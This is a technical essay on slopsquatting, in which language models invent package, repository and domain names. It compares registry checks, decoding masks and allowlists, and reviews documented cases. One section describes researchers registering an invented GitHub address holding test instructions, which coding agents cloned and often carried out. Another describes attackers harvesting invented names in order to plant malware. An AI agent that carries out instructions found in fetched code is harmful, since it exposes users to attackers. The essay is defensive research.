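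The cost depends on how often the model has to try again. If a share r of answers contain an invented name, and each attempt is independent of the last, the system needs on average

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

calls for each accepted answer. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 11.6 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's unprotected answers contained at least one invented package, which gives 1.13 calls. PackMonitor's mask slowed the same model by 13 percent, so the average cost is about the same. By this estimate, which ignores the time for lookups, retrying would be cheaper than masking for three of the other four models and about equal for Llama 3.1. However, the mask adds a little to every answer, while a single retry roughly doubles the wait for the user who needs it.

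Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because models tend to repeat the names they invent. DeepSeek-Coder's 155 invented packages in that test included only 74 different names. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in twenty always led to an invented name. Users who sent those prompts would get no answer, however many retries the system allowed. Switching to a second model may not help either. Churilov found 104 names that all five models, from four companies, had invented.

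Masking avoids that outcome by always letting the model continue with some listed name, but it also hides cases where the model would have chosen an unlisted one. In the three-package example, the mask blocked `-tables`, and the user saw only `pypdf`. The decoder could record the preferred token it blocked, but not the rest of the name, because the model never generated it. With rejection, a developer can inspect the whole invented name and the prompt that led to it, and the system in *Names Can Hurt* logs every attempt. A developer can use such a log to find requests that the registry doesn't serve.

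### Names in places the check does not read

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that the mechanism covers every route by which an identifier takes effect. For package names, existing software covers only some of these routes. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) presents a checker that reads the import statements in Python code, which load packages, and looks up the names on PyPI. The table compares it with PackMonitor, the system in *Names Can Hurt* and the software that Churilov wrote to count invented names.

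| Software | Install commands in code blocks | Install commands in prose | Import statements | Requirements files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Names Can Hurt* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Churilov (`pip`) | First package only | First package only | Yes | No |

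None of the four reads requirements files. Liu and colleagues note that PackMonitor also does not cover Dockerfiles (instructions for building a software environment) or the configuration files of automated build systems. Churilov's program skips newer installers such as `uv` and `poetry`. Developers could add support for all of these, but they would have to keep adding more as tools change.

Import statements contain module names, which can differ from package names, as `google.protobuf` does from `protobuf`. A checker that treats every module name as a package name will therefore flag some correct imports as invented. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of names that every model had supposedly invented, because they were correct imports of this kind.

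An invented name can also move from generated code to an install command. Park (2025), in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, asked OpenAI's Deep Research agent for a simple web application. The code failed when Park ran it, and the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`, which was not on PyPI. A mask on install commands would make the agent recommend a real package, but the program would already depend on something that doesn't exist, so it would probably still fail.

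### Agents that look names up

Coding agents can search the web or query a registry before they name a package. To test whether this helps, Park first ran 100 model-written web-development tasks on ordinary models, then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages on three coding agents. The agents invented roughly half as many packages as the models. Cursor, which Park had equipped with current software documentation, a web search and a tool for breaking down problems, invented the fewest, though it still invented some.

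Ten hand-run tasks can't give a reliable rate, and some of the tasks contained false names. One specified "the latest GraphitORM" and "the latest Morpher library", and Cursor listed `graphitorm` and `morpher`, neither of which was on PyPI. In another task it listed `serverless` and `serverless-python-requirements`, which Park traces to the JavaScript ecosystem. A web search could easily confirm that those two exist, but they belong to the wrong registry. Park describes Cursor's setup as checking each name against a live index, but none of the three added tools, as Park describes them, looks names up directly on PyPI.

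*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) more directly measures the effect of searching, using recently created GitHub repositories. To copy a repository, an agent needs the names of both the repository and its owner, but the user had supplied only the repository's name. When the command-line version of Cursor searched first, 93.4 percent of the outcomes were correct. When it did not, it invented 99.1 percent of the addresses.

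Whether the agent searched depended on the model and on the wording of the request. With Claude Opus it searched readily and invented no addresses, while with Claude Sonnet it avoided searching and invented 71.5 percent of them. The gap between searching and not searching therefore partly reflects differences between models, but it is probably too large for those differences to explain fully. When lookup is optional, coverage depends on whether the model chooses to search each time.

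### Checking at the point of effect

Software can instead check a name just before it is used. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tests a program that the agent can't skip, which verifies a package's name, source and version before every installation, before any of the package's code can run. The source matters because an installer can fetch packages from places other than PyPI, where the same name may refer to a different package. Agents in the study often installed malicious packages that the same models could recognise when asked. The check, together with a prompt about security, closed most of the gap between recognising these packages and avoiding them.

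A check at the installer works the same way whether the name came from a chat answer, a requirements file or a person's typing. It has to be present wherever installation happens, so a check on a developer's laptop does nothing for a command that a colleague copies to another machine. Tools for agents have this kind of check built in, since a server can't run a tool it doesn't have. Citations in prose have no equivalent, because a reader can believe a reference without opening it, so they have to be checked in the text.

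Checking at the installer also shortens the time between the check and the use. Liu and colleagues promise only that a package name is valid when the model writes it, according to the list it was given, and the registry may change before anyone runs the install command. About 1 percent of the invented names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months, and someone registered one of them with malware after the models had produced it. An install command that at first failed harmlessly could therefore install a stranger's code months later. Saved lookup results, which the import checker uses to avoid repeated queries, can be out of date for the same reason.

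A live lookup at installation would not solve this problem, because the name exists by October. An installer that accepts only packages on a list approved in April would reject that name, but the list, like any outdated copy of a registry, would also lack newer legitimate packages.

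## Missing, outdated and hostile registry entries

The third premise of the argument for restriction is that the registry is complete, current and free of malicious entries. A registry can lack an item that is real and in use. It can also keep an entry that its owner abandoned years ago or whose contents the registry has withdrawn, or contain one that an attacker planted. A check against the registry rejects a correct name if its entry is missing, and accepts a name that nobody should use if its entry is stale or planted.

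Which of these faults are common depends on who can add entries to the registry. Anyone can add a package to PyPI or npm, which held about 857,000 and 4.2 million names respectively in July 2026, according to Churilov. Web domains are almost as open, since registering one is cheap and nearly instant. ICD-10-CM's publishers decide what goes in and change it on set dates, so an attacker can't add a diagnosis code. But a hospital that kept using the old list after October 1, 2026 would reject the new codes and accept the deleted ones.

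### Real names that the list lacks

The simplest cause of a missing entry is an outdated copy of the registry. Churilov first checked names against package lists from 2025, then rechecked 2,464 of them against the live registries in November 2026. Of these, 161 (6.5 percent) belonged to packages that already existed when the models wrote the names in April, so the names were valid but missing from the outdated lists. PackMonitor's copy of PyPI is also outdated. By July 2026, the live registry had about 150,000 more names than the copy.

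Other real names were never in the registry. Ember, a framework for building web applications, has a module called `@ember/service`, which programmers get by installing the package `ember-source`. npm has no package called `@ember/service`, so a lookup finds nothing whether the name appears in a correct import or an incorrect install command.

An early version of Churilov's list of names that all five models had invented included 18 npm names. Socket, a security company, reviewed these 18, four of which were Ember modules. Churilov still counts the four as invented, arguing that models extend the naming pattern to install commands. But the study excludes correct import names only for Python, so some mentions of the Ember names may well be correct code. The four names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of npm names on the current list.

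For Python, Churilov used a table that links about 1,157 module names to the packages that contain them. This removed 144 to 207 names per model from the count of invented names, more than any other correction. Together, the corrections lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

*Names Can Hurt*, by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, translates module names into package names using a table of only 24 entries, and consults it only when PyPI has no package under the module's name. It checks PyPI first for security. For example, programmers load the image-processing package `opencv-python` under the module name `cv2`. If the software always translated `cv2` into `opencv-python`, it would approve a command to install `cv2` even after an attacker had registered that name. Because it looks up `cv2` on PyPI first, any package registered under that name has to pass a further check.

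Private packages are missing from public registries by design. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, Schipper (2026) looked up the 34 package names that coding agents on one laptop had tried to install during August 2026. Only one was absent from both npm and PyPI, a tool Schipper had written but never published.

Sometimes the missing name comes from a project's own documentation. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions of MikroORM, a database tool, to run `mikro-orm-esm`. Nobody had published a package with that name. A model that gave the same instruction would be repeating its source accurately, but a registry lookup should still reject the name, because a stranger could have registered it.

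### Stale and withdrawn entries

In the same post, Schipper looked up four names from *Names Can Hurt* on PyPI. All four existed, but in each case the package developers usually want has a different name.

| Name | Latest version on PyPI | Last release | Package usually wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pil` | 1.1.6 | Long dormant | `pillow` |
| `faiss` | 1.5.3 | April 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `tabula` | 1.0.5 | November 2012 | `tabula-py` |
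| `haystack` | 0.42 | July 2017 | `haystack-ai` |

A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats tables as plain text and does not handle PDFs. Raj and Sahu say the `haystack` project became `haystack-ai`, but Schipper found that the old name belongs to an unrelated tool that searches the memory of a running program.

Open registries also contain many near-empty entries. An early version of Schipper's script mistook the ordinary words `installation`, `both` and `binaries` in the agents' prose for package names. All three are registered, but `binaries` has no published versions, and the description of `both` is an error message about a missing file.

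When npm removes malware, it leaves a placeholder under the package's name, so the name still exists. PyPI leaves no placeholder, so a lookup should fail. Churilov found that the models suggested 13 npm names with such placeholders and 10 PyPI names with a record of malware from before 2026, so at least 23 of the suggested names had hosted malware.

One example is `unused-imports`. The real package, which finds unneeded lines in JavaScript code, is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the malicious package still received 233 downloads a week in early February, even though npm had put it under a security hold. Some of those downloads may have come from AI recommendations, and others from old documentation or projects that already depended on the package.

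### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting adapts an older attack called typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for a person to type it by mistake. A slopsquatter relies on a model's mistake instead. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* credits the term to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation.

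An attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names they invent and uploads malware under one of them. Uploading is free. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model fees for a survey large enough to find such names.

That survey repeated a study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), with newer models. Churilov gave each of five models the original study's 39,969 questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help, and a language model wrote the rest. Five answers were missing, which left the 199,840 mentioned earlier.

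| Model | Python mentions invented | JavaScript mentions invented | All mentions invented | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
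| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mention and the lowest by answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may also have affected its results.

In the 2024 study, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7 percent. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59 percent, about the same as the best of the five newer models. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the newer group, does about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov doesn't extend this finding to the smaller open models that many people run on their own machines.

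These rates could be too low. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, and the software that counted package names didn't read requirements files. But none of the models could search the web or query a registry, which may have raised the rates.

#### Names that several models invent

An attacker gains most from a name that many models produce. On average, two models in the study shared 22 percent of the distinct names that either invented. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, which account for 2,699 mentions. Just over half of the 104 differ by a single character from a registered package's name.

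Churilov suggests that models from different companies learn these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, where packages often appear under their module names or informal names. If so, a company that improves its own training won't stop other companies' models from producing the same names.

Outsiders can register only some of these names. PyPI bans some names and treats different spellings as the same name. Its security team reported that these rules left 41 of the 109 Python names on Churilov's earlier list open to registration, but did not specify which. Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names open. The Python list has since changed too much for the figure of 41 to still apply, and Churilov gives no updated figure.

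#### How many invented names become packages

Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which was public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. The names that fewer than five models had invented remained unpublished, so comparing the two groups could test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1 percent of each group. Before checking the registries, Churilov set a main comparison that matched published and unpublished names by length and by how often models produced them. People had registered none of the 87 published names in that comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

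This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. The study included so few names that it could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. Churilov also knows of only 20 downloads of the archived list and one public copy of the repository, so attackers may never have seen the list.

Of the 25 packages that people registered, npm removed one as malware and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or to people reserving a name. Between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 names therefore received malware in those six months.

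An existence check is worth having because about 99 percent of the invented names were still unregistered after six months, and the check would still have stopped them. But the percentage counts every name equally, while an attacker can register the name that models produce most often. Churilov also points out that some training methods use the registry to label names as real or invented. Such a method would label an invented name as real if an attacker had registered it first.

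### Checking the entry as well as the name

An existence check can't stop a planted package once it is on PyPI. Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check of each existing package's name and PyPI record. They tested the system on 300 requests for Python code, 105 of them written to provoke invented package names. The system used Llama 3.1 8B first and switched to the larger Llama 3.3 70B when the smaller model failed.

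The software evaluated package names 823 times and flagged them 179 times. In 89 of those cases, PyPI had no such package. In the other 90, which involved 36 different names, the package existed and only the second check flagged it. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the package names the models invented were already on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

Their list of names suggests a less alarming explanation for many of these flags. `pil` received 36 of the 90, and `PIL` is the correct module name for loading `pillow`. Likewise, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are the correct module names for `faiss-cpu`, `tabula-py`, `haystack-ai`, `camelot-py` and `scikit-image`. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags.

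The software reads import statements as well as install commands, and it consults its table of module names only when PyPI has no package by that name. Since PyPI has a package called `pil`, a correct line such as `from PIL import Image` could trigger a flag. Raj and Sahu don't report how many flags came from imports, so a large part of the 54 may be false alarms. But an install command that used any of the six names would fetch the wrong package, and an existence check would let it through.

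#### How the classifier works

The second check is a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Eight of its ten features come from the package's name, including its length, whether it contains words such as `super` or `magic`, and how closely it resembles one of 15,000 popular packages. The other two, the number of maintainers and whether the PyPI record links to GitHub, provide 82 percent of the classifier's signal.

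A much simpler rule did as well as the random forest, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against 0.98. It flagged a package only if the record showed neither a maintainer nor a GitHub link.

Both scores are based on very little data. Raj and Sahu tested the classifier on package names from seven models, with only 2 to 12 invented names in each test set. For the two models with only two invented names each, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, the full range of possible scores.

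The result may also not hold in live use. According to Raj and Sahu, PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to administrators, so the maintainer count is zero for most packages. The simple rule would then depend on the GitHub link alone and flag most packages without one.

A flag shows that a package has a thin record, but many harmless packages have one too. Raj and Sahu expect new legitimate packages to look suspicious for months, because they have few links and their names don't resemble any on the list of popular names. One flagged package, `taskgraph`, is probably a Mozilla project. Raj and Sahu haven't inspected all the flagged packages to see which are harmful, or tested whether an attacker could escape the classifier by making a package's record look normal, for example by adding a GitHub link.

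### Documented cases

Durnas describes an early demonstration that people install packages under names that models invented. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist, and uploaded an empty package under that name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

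Another invented name, `react-codeshift`, spread to 237 code repositories before anyone registered it. The name merges those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces it to a batch of 47 instruction files for coding agents, written by a language model and published in October 2025. Other developers copied the files, mostly without changes, though one version was in Japanese.

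Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners download everything. Over the next five days it had one to four downloads a day, when an unused package would have had none. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but the numbers are tiny and a download count doesn't show who downloaded the package.

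No attacker was involved in either case. The package `unused-imports` did contain malware, and the security company Koi lists it as part of a campaign called PhantomRaven. Koi believes the attackers chose names that AI assistants might suggest, and Hackaday's *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM’s Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) gives the same account. Durnas also thinks slopsquatting is happening, but says nobody can prove what the attackers intended. A person in a hurry could also easily shorten `eslint-plugin-unused-imports` to `unused-imports`.

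The motive is just as unclear in a larger attack from August 2026, when someone published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls this slopsquatting in its headline, but acknowledges in the text that a program may have generated the names at random. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 packages and reports that the attackers generated many accounts and published a few packages from each.

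These cases show that models repeat certain invented names, that people and probably agents install packages with those names, and that attackers publish malware under names of this kind. None of the cases shows that an attacker took a name from a model's output.

### Invented repositories and web domains

The same problem affects other open registries. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* calls the GitHub version "adversarial hallusquatting". It tested six models without web search by giving them a repository's name and asking for its address. They named the wrong owner 92.4 percent of the time for ten recent projects and 0.9 percent for five well-known old ones. Some of the invented owner names were not registered on GitHub, so an attacker could have registered them.

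The researchers registered one such address themselves and put test instructions in it. Six coding assistants then copied the repository in 7 to 20 of 20 trials, and often carried out the instructions. In many other answers, the owner was a real but unrelated account, which a check on the owner's name would accept.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* proposes that platforms forbid two owners from using the same repository name, or register the names that models are most likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. Forbidding shared names would also block much ordinary use, since many unrelated projects have the same name.

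*Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two small models from 2025 with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, designed to draw out invented web addresses. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, which led to about 250,000 unregistered domains. Another 13,229 addresses were already on record as malicious and would have passed an existence check.

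Unit 42 then watched the unregistered domains. In several cases, an attacker registered one between 18 and 51 days after a model generated it, and used it to imitate a postal service or a betting company. In another case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it, so the attacker can't have learned of it from Unit 42's prompts.

Unit 42 concludes that models and attackers arrive at the same predictable names. That seems right, but attackers were choosing plausible brand domains long before language models existed. Some of the 250,000 names under observation would have been registered anyway. Only a comparison with similar names that no model produced could show how much the models increase registrations.

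### Approved lists and what they leave out

A team can avoid most planted entries by letting the model name only packages that someone has vetted. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when. Software could automate such a check with a rule such as a minimum age, but a curated allowlist requires a person to approve each package. The table shows how four measures would treat four packages, assuming reviewers approved `keyv`, a popular storage library, and left out `tabula`.

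| Package | Existence check | Minimum age of one year | List of approved names | List of approved versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `react-codeshift` on the day Eriksen registered it | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `tabula`, last released in 2012 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Infected version of `keyv` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| New legitimate package | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects until reviewed | Rejects until reviewed |

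Requiring packages to be at least one year old would have excluded all 25 of the invented names that people registered during Churilov's study. This rule would not block older packages, whether they are merely unrelated, like `tabula`, or newly dangerous, like `keyv`.

On August 4, 2026, attackers compromised the maintainer of `keyv` and released infected versions of the package, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). `keyv` had received more than 600 million downloads in the previous month. The malware then used stolen credentials to infect other packages, more than 400 in all. According to the timeline in SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise* (2026), all the known infected releases appeared in less than four hours.

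Checks on age and publisher fail here because the package was old and the release came from the right account. A list of approved versions would have blocked the new release because nobody had approved it, but it would also hold back an urgent security fix until someone reviewed it.

Reviewers also have to consider which other packages an approved package installs. `flat-cache` was among the infected packages, and many projects receive it only because ESLint, a widely used code checker, includes it. A package can also fetch code from outside the registry. Durnas explains that some malicious npm packages contain nothing harmful themselves but download malware from another server during installation.

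The main drawback of a curated list is that it brings back the problem of missing entries. The 15,000 popular packages that Raj and Sahu use for comparison make up less than 2 percent of the names on PyPI. Most developers would seldom need anything else, but someone working in a narrow scientific field might need a package with a few hundred users and a single maintainer, which an automatic check would probably reject. A company also has to add its own private packages to the list.

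A team that uses a few hundred packages can review each addition, and it can keep the list strict because the reviewers know what the work requires. The maker of a general coding assistant doesn't know in advance what users will work on, so a short list would often lack a package they need, and a list long enough to avoid this would be very hard to review.

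## What happens to the answer when an invented name is blocked

A mask stops a model from finishing an invented name, but the model still has to write something in its place. It may write the entry the user needs or a wrong entry. If the list includes an *abstention option*, a permitted output that means "no entry fits", the model may write that instead.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests for a package (the figures are made up). It names the right package 900 times, a wrong listed package 60 times and an invented package 40 times. A developer then adds a mask without an abstention option. Of the 40 answers that had contained an invented name, 15 now contain the right package and 25 contain a wrong listed one. The table compares this with a lookup check that withholds every answer containing an unlisted name.

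| Method | Right | Wrong entry | Invented name | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Lookup check | 900 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Mask | 915 | 85 | 0 | 0 |

The mask raises right answers from 900 to 915 and lowers errors from 100 to 85. But a lookup could have caught 40 of the 100 errors made without the mask, and it can't catch any of the 85 made with it. A developer who already runs a lookup check would get 15 more right answers from the mask, but also 25 more errors that the lookup can't detect.

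More generally, let c, w and h be the shares of right answers, wrong entries and invented names before masking. Of the answers with invented names, let a be the share that become right and b the share that become abstentions. After masking,

right answers = c + a·h

wrong entries = w + (1 − a − b)·h

abstentions = b·h

Whether the mask is better than the lookup check depends on how much harm a wrong entry does. If a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong entry is worth −k, the mask is better when a > k(1 − a − b). In the example, a is 0.375 and b is 0, so the mask is better only if k is below 0.6. If a wrong package did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, and b were still 0, more than 90 percent of the blocked names would have to turn into right answers for the mask to be better.

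These formulas assume that the mask doesn't change the other answers. If the decoder always takes the most likely token, this assumption holds whenever the model would have written a listed name exactly, because the mask never blocks that token. It can fail when the model would have expressed a valid answer in words that the list doesn't allow, which can easily happen with a refusal.

### How masking distorts the choice between entries

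How often blocking an invented name leads to a right answer depends partly on what the model has learned. It also depends on the decoder, because a mask checks only whether a token can lead to a listed name, not how likely the model is to finish that name.

Suppose a list has two entries, A and B. The model starts A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After the beginning of A, it completes the real name with a probability of only 0.05, because it nearly always continues to an invented name with the same beginning. After the beginning of B, it completes the real name with probability 0.9. Without a mask, the probabilities are:

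- A: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03
- B: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- an invented name: 1 − 0.03 − 0.36 = 0.61

If we discard the invented names, A makes up 0.03 / 0.39, or about 8 percent, of what remains, and B makes up 92 percent. If we mask instead, the first step doesn't change, because both beginnings can lead to a real entry, and the decoder starts A 60 percent of the time. At the second step the mask blocks every ending except the real one, so the decoder has to finish A. It therefore writes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A decoder that always takes the most likely token would write A every time.

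For any entry y, let Z_t be the share of the model's probability that the mask leaves unblocked at step t on the way to y. Then

masked probability of y = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

For A this is 0.03 / (1 × 0.05) = 0.6, and for B it is 0.36 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.4. Discarding the invented names would instead divide both 0.03 and 0.36 by 0.39. Masking multiplies A's original probability by 20 and B's by only 1.1, because the model was much less likely to finish A.

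If B is the right entry, masking raises accuracy from 36 to 40 percent but also raises the share of wrong entries from 3 to 60 percent. Only about 7 percent of the blocked names become right answers. That share would have been 92 percent if the decoder had kept the model's relative probabilities for the valid names.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. A programmer using version 2.0 wants the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44 percent, is `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21 percent, is the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. When a mask blocks `matrix_rank`, the most likely output is `matrix_power`, an existing function that multiplies a matrix by itself. Its probability rises from 0.20 to 57.70 percent because its name begins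 with the same tokens as `matrix_rank`.

### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely, reject any answer with an unlisted name and try again. If the settings stay the same, the accepted answers keep the model's proportions, 8 to 92 in the example. Getting a valid answer there takes about 2.6 attempts on average (1 / 0.39), and it takes far more if valid answers are rare. The retry system in *Names Can Hurt* raises the temperature after each failure, so its later attempts don't preserve these proportions.

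The distortion also disappears if every permitted answer is a single token, because no earlier token can then lock the decoder into the wrong beginning. This is an advantage of having the model choose from a short numbered list.

#### Learning from earlier answers

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines c as the probability that the model would complete a partial text into a permitted string if it continued without a mask. A decoder that multiplied each token's probability by the c of the resulting text would preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid answers. Masking leaves c out, in effect setting it to 1 for every permitted token. In the example, c is actually 0.05 after the beginning of A and 0.9 after the beginning of B.

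Calculating c exactly requires considering every possible continuation, which is rarely feasible. ASAp, the algorithm Park and colleagues propose, starts with ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c after each answer. If the first answer is A, ASAp records that the mask blocked 95 percent of the probability on that path. For the next answer, A's weight is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and B's is still 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so A's probability falls from 60 to 7 percent. Once ASAp has also tried B, A's probability settles at the correct 8 percent.

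ASAp's first answer is no better than with masking, so it has no advantage for a user who asks a question only once. It also learns slowly when many errors are possible, because it has to encounter each error before it can adjust for it, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out. This is a problem for package names, since a model can invent a very large number of them.

#### Going back

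AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' system, corrects the first answer by going back to earlier tokens. In the PyTorch example, the decoder has written `matrix_` when the mask blocks 99.59 percent of the model's probability for the next token. The decoder then recalculates the probability of the first token, `matrix`, which drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. To match the new figure, it keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9 percent and otherwise replaces it with another token, such as the start of `linalg`. Li and colleagues prove that the names the decoder has explored then appear with the same relative probabilities the model gives them.

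One test of this used 419 functions whose names gained a longer prefix in version 2 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The models had to use each function without being told the version, while the mask allowed only version 2 names. A second test used 1,000 real code files from GitHub that call such functions. The table shows how often the first attempt exactly matched the correct name.

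| Model | 419 functions: no mask | Mask | AdapTrack | GitHub files: no mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7% | 10.3% | 45.4% | 15.9% | 29.8% | 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9% | 21.2% | 60.9% | 19.6% | 34.4% | 46.8% |

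Without a mask, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the version 1 name for 61.6 percent of the functions, and all of those names are invalid in version 2. Masking raised its accuracy by 11.2 points, so, as a rough estimate, at most 18 percent of the blocked names became right answers.

The gains are probably larger than they would be for most names, because Li and colleagues designed the first test to expose the distortion and the second uses the same family of functions. On general programming problems, where the mask enforced the rules of a typed language, AdapTrack usually beat masking by a few points at most. AdapTrack made about 20 percent more calls to the model than masking when the old names were valid, and about 60 percent more when they weren't.

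#### Predicting dead ends in advance

In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues at UCLA train a small separate model to estimate c before anyone asks a question. Their system generates 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and records which are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the next token and the parser's current position in the grammar. During generation, the decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

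Strings of five binary digits illustrate the problem. The grammar permits `00000` and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the language model assigns every string the same probability, each of the 17 permitted strings should appear 1/17 of the time. With masking, the model still picks 0 as the first digit half of the time. `00000` is then the only permitted string, so it appears in half of the answers.

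Özgü and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to test their method on 14 small grammars for formulas. The simpler of their two full versions came closer than masking to the model's own distribution on 12 of the 14. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was faster than masking because it avoided some needlessly long answers. It did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, which joined two tables. *The Parser Already Knows* reports that with a full grammar for the query language SQL, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one answer, while the new method took 3 to 4 seconds.

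The developer has to train a new predictor for each grammar, and these grammars are far smaller than a registry with 700,000 names. The experiments measured only closeness to the model's own distribution, not whether the answers were right. None of the corrections can help if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong entry than to the right one.

### Whether constraints make models less accurate

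The corrections take the model's preferences as given. Researchers also disagree about whether a constraint damages the reasoning that produces those preferences.

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. The models answered either in plain text or in a structured format such as JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a labelled field. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0 percent in plain text and 49.3 percent when the prompt specified the JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's hardly changed.

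A mask can't have caused those losses, because in that comparison the format came only from instructions in the prompt. A separate test did enforce valid JSON, on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. In every response, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

On classification tasks, however, which are closer to choosing from a registry, enforced JSON did about as well as plain text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better with enforced JSON at choosing which of 49 diseases a patient had. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced mistakes.

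#### The request and the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. For six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or no accuracy from the request, but one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when the provider enforced formats other than JSON.

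*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, while enforcing JSON lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of a mask evidently varies so much between models that an average is a poor guide to any one of them.

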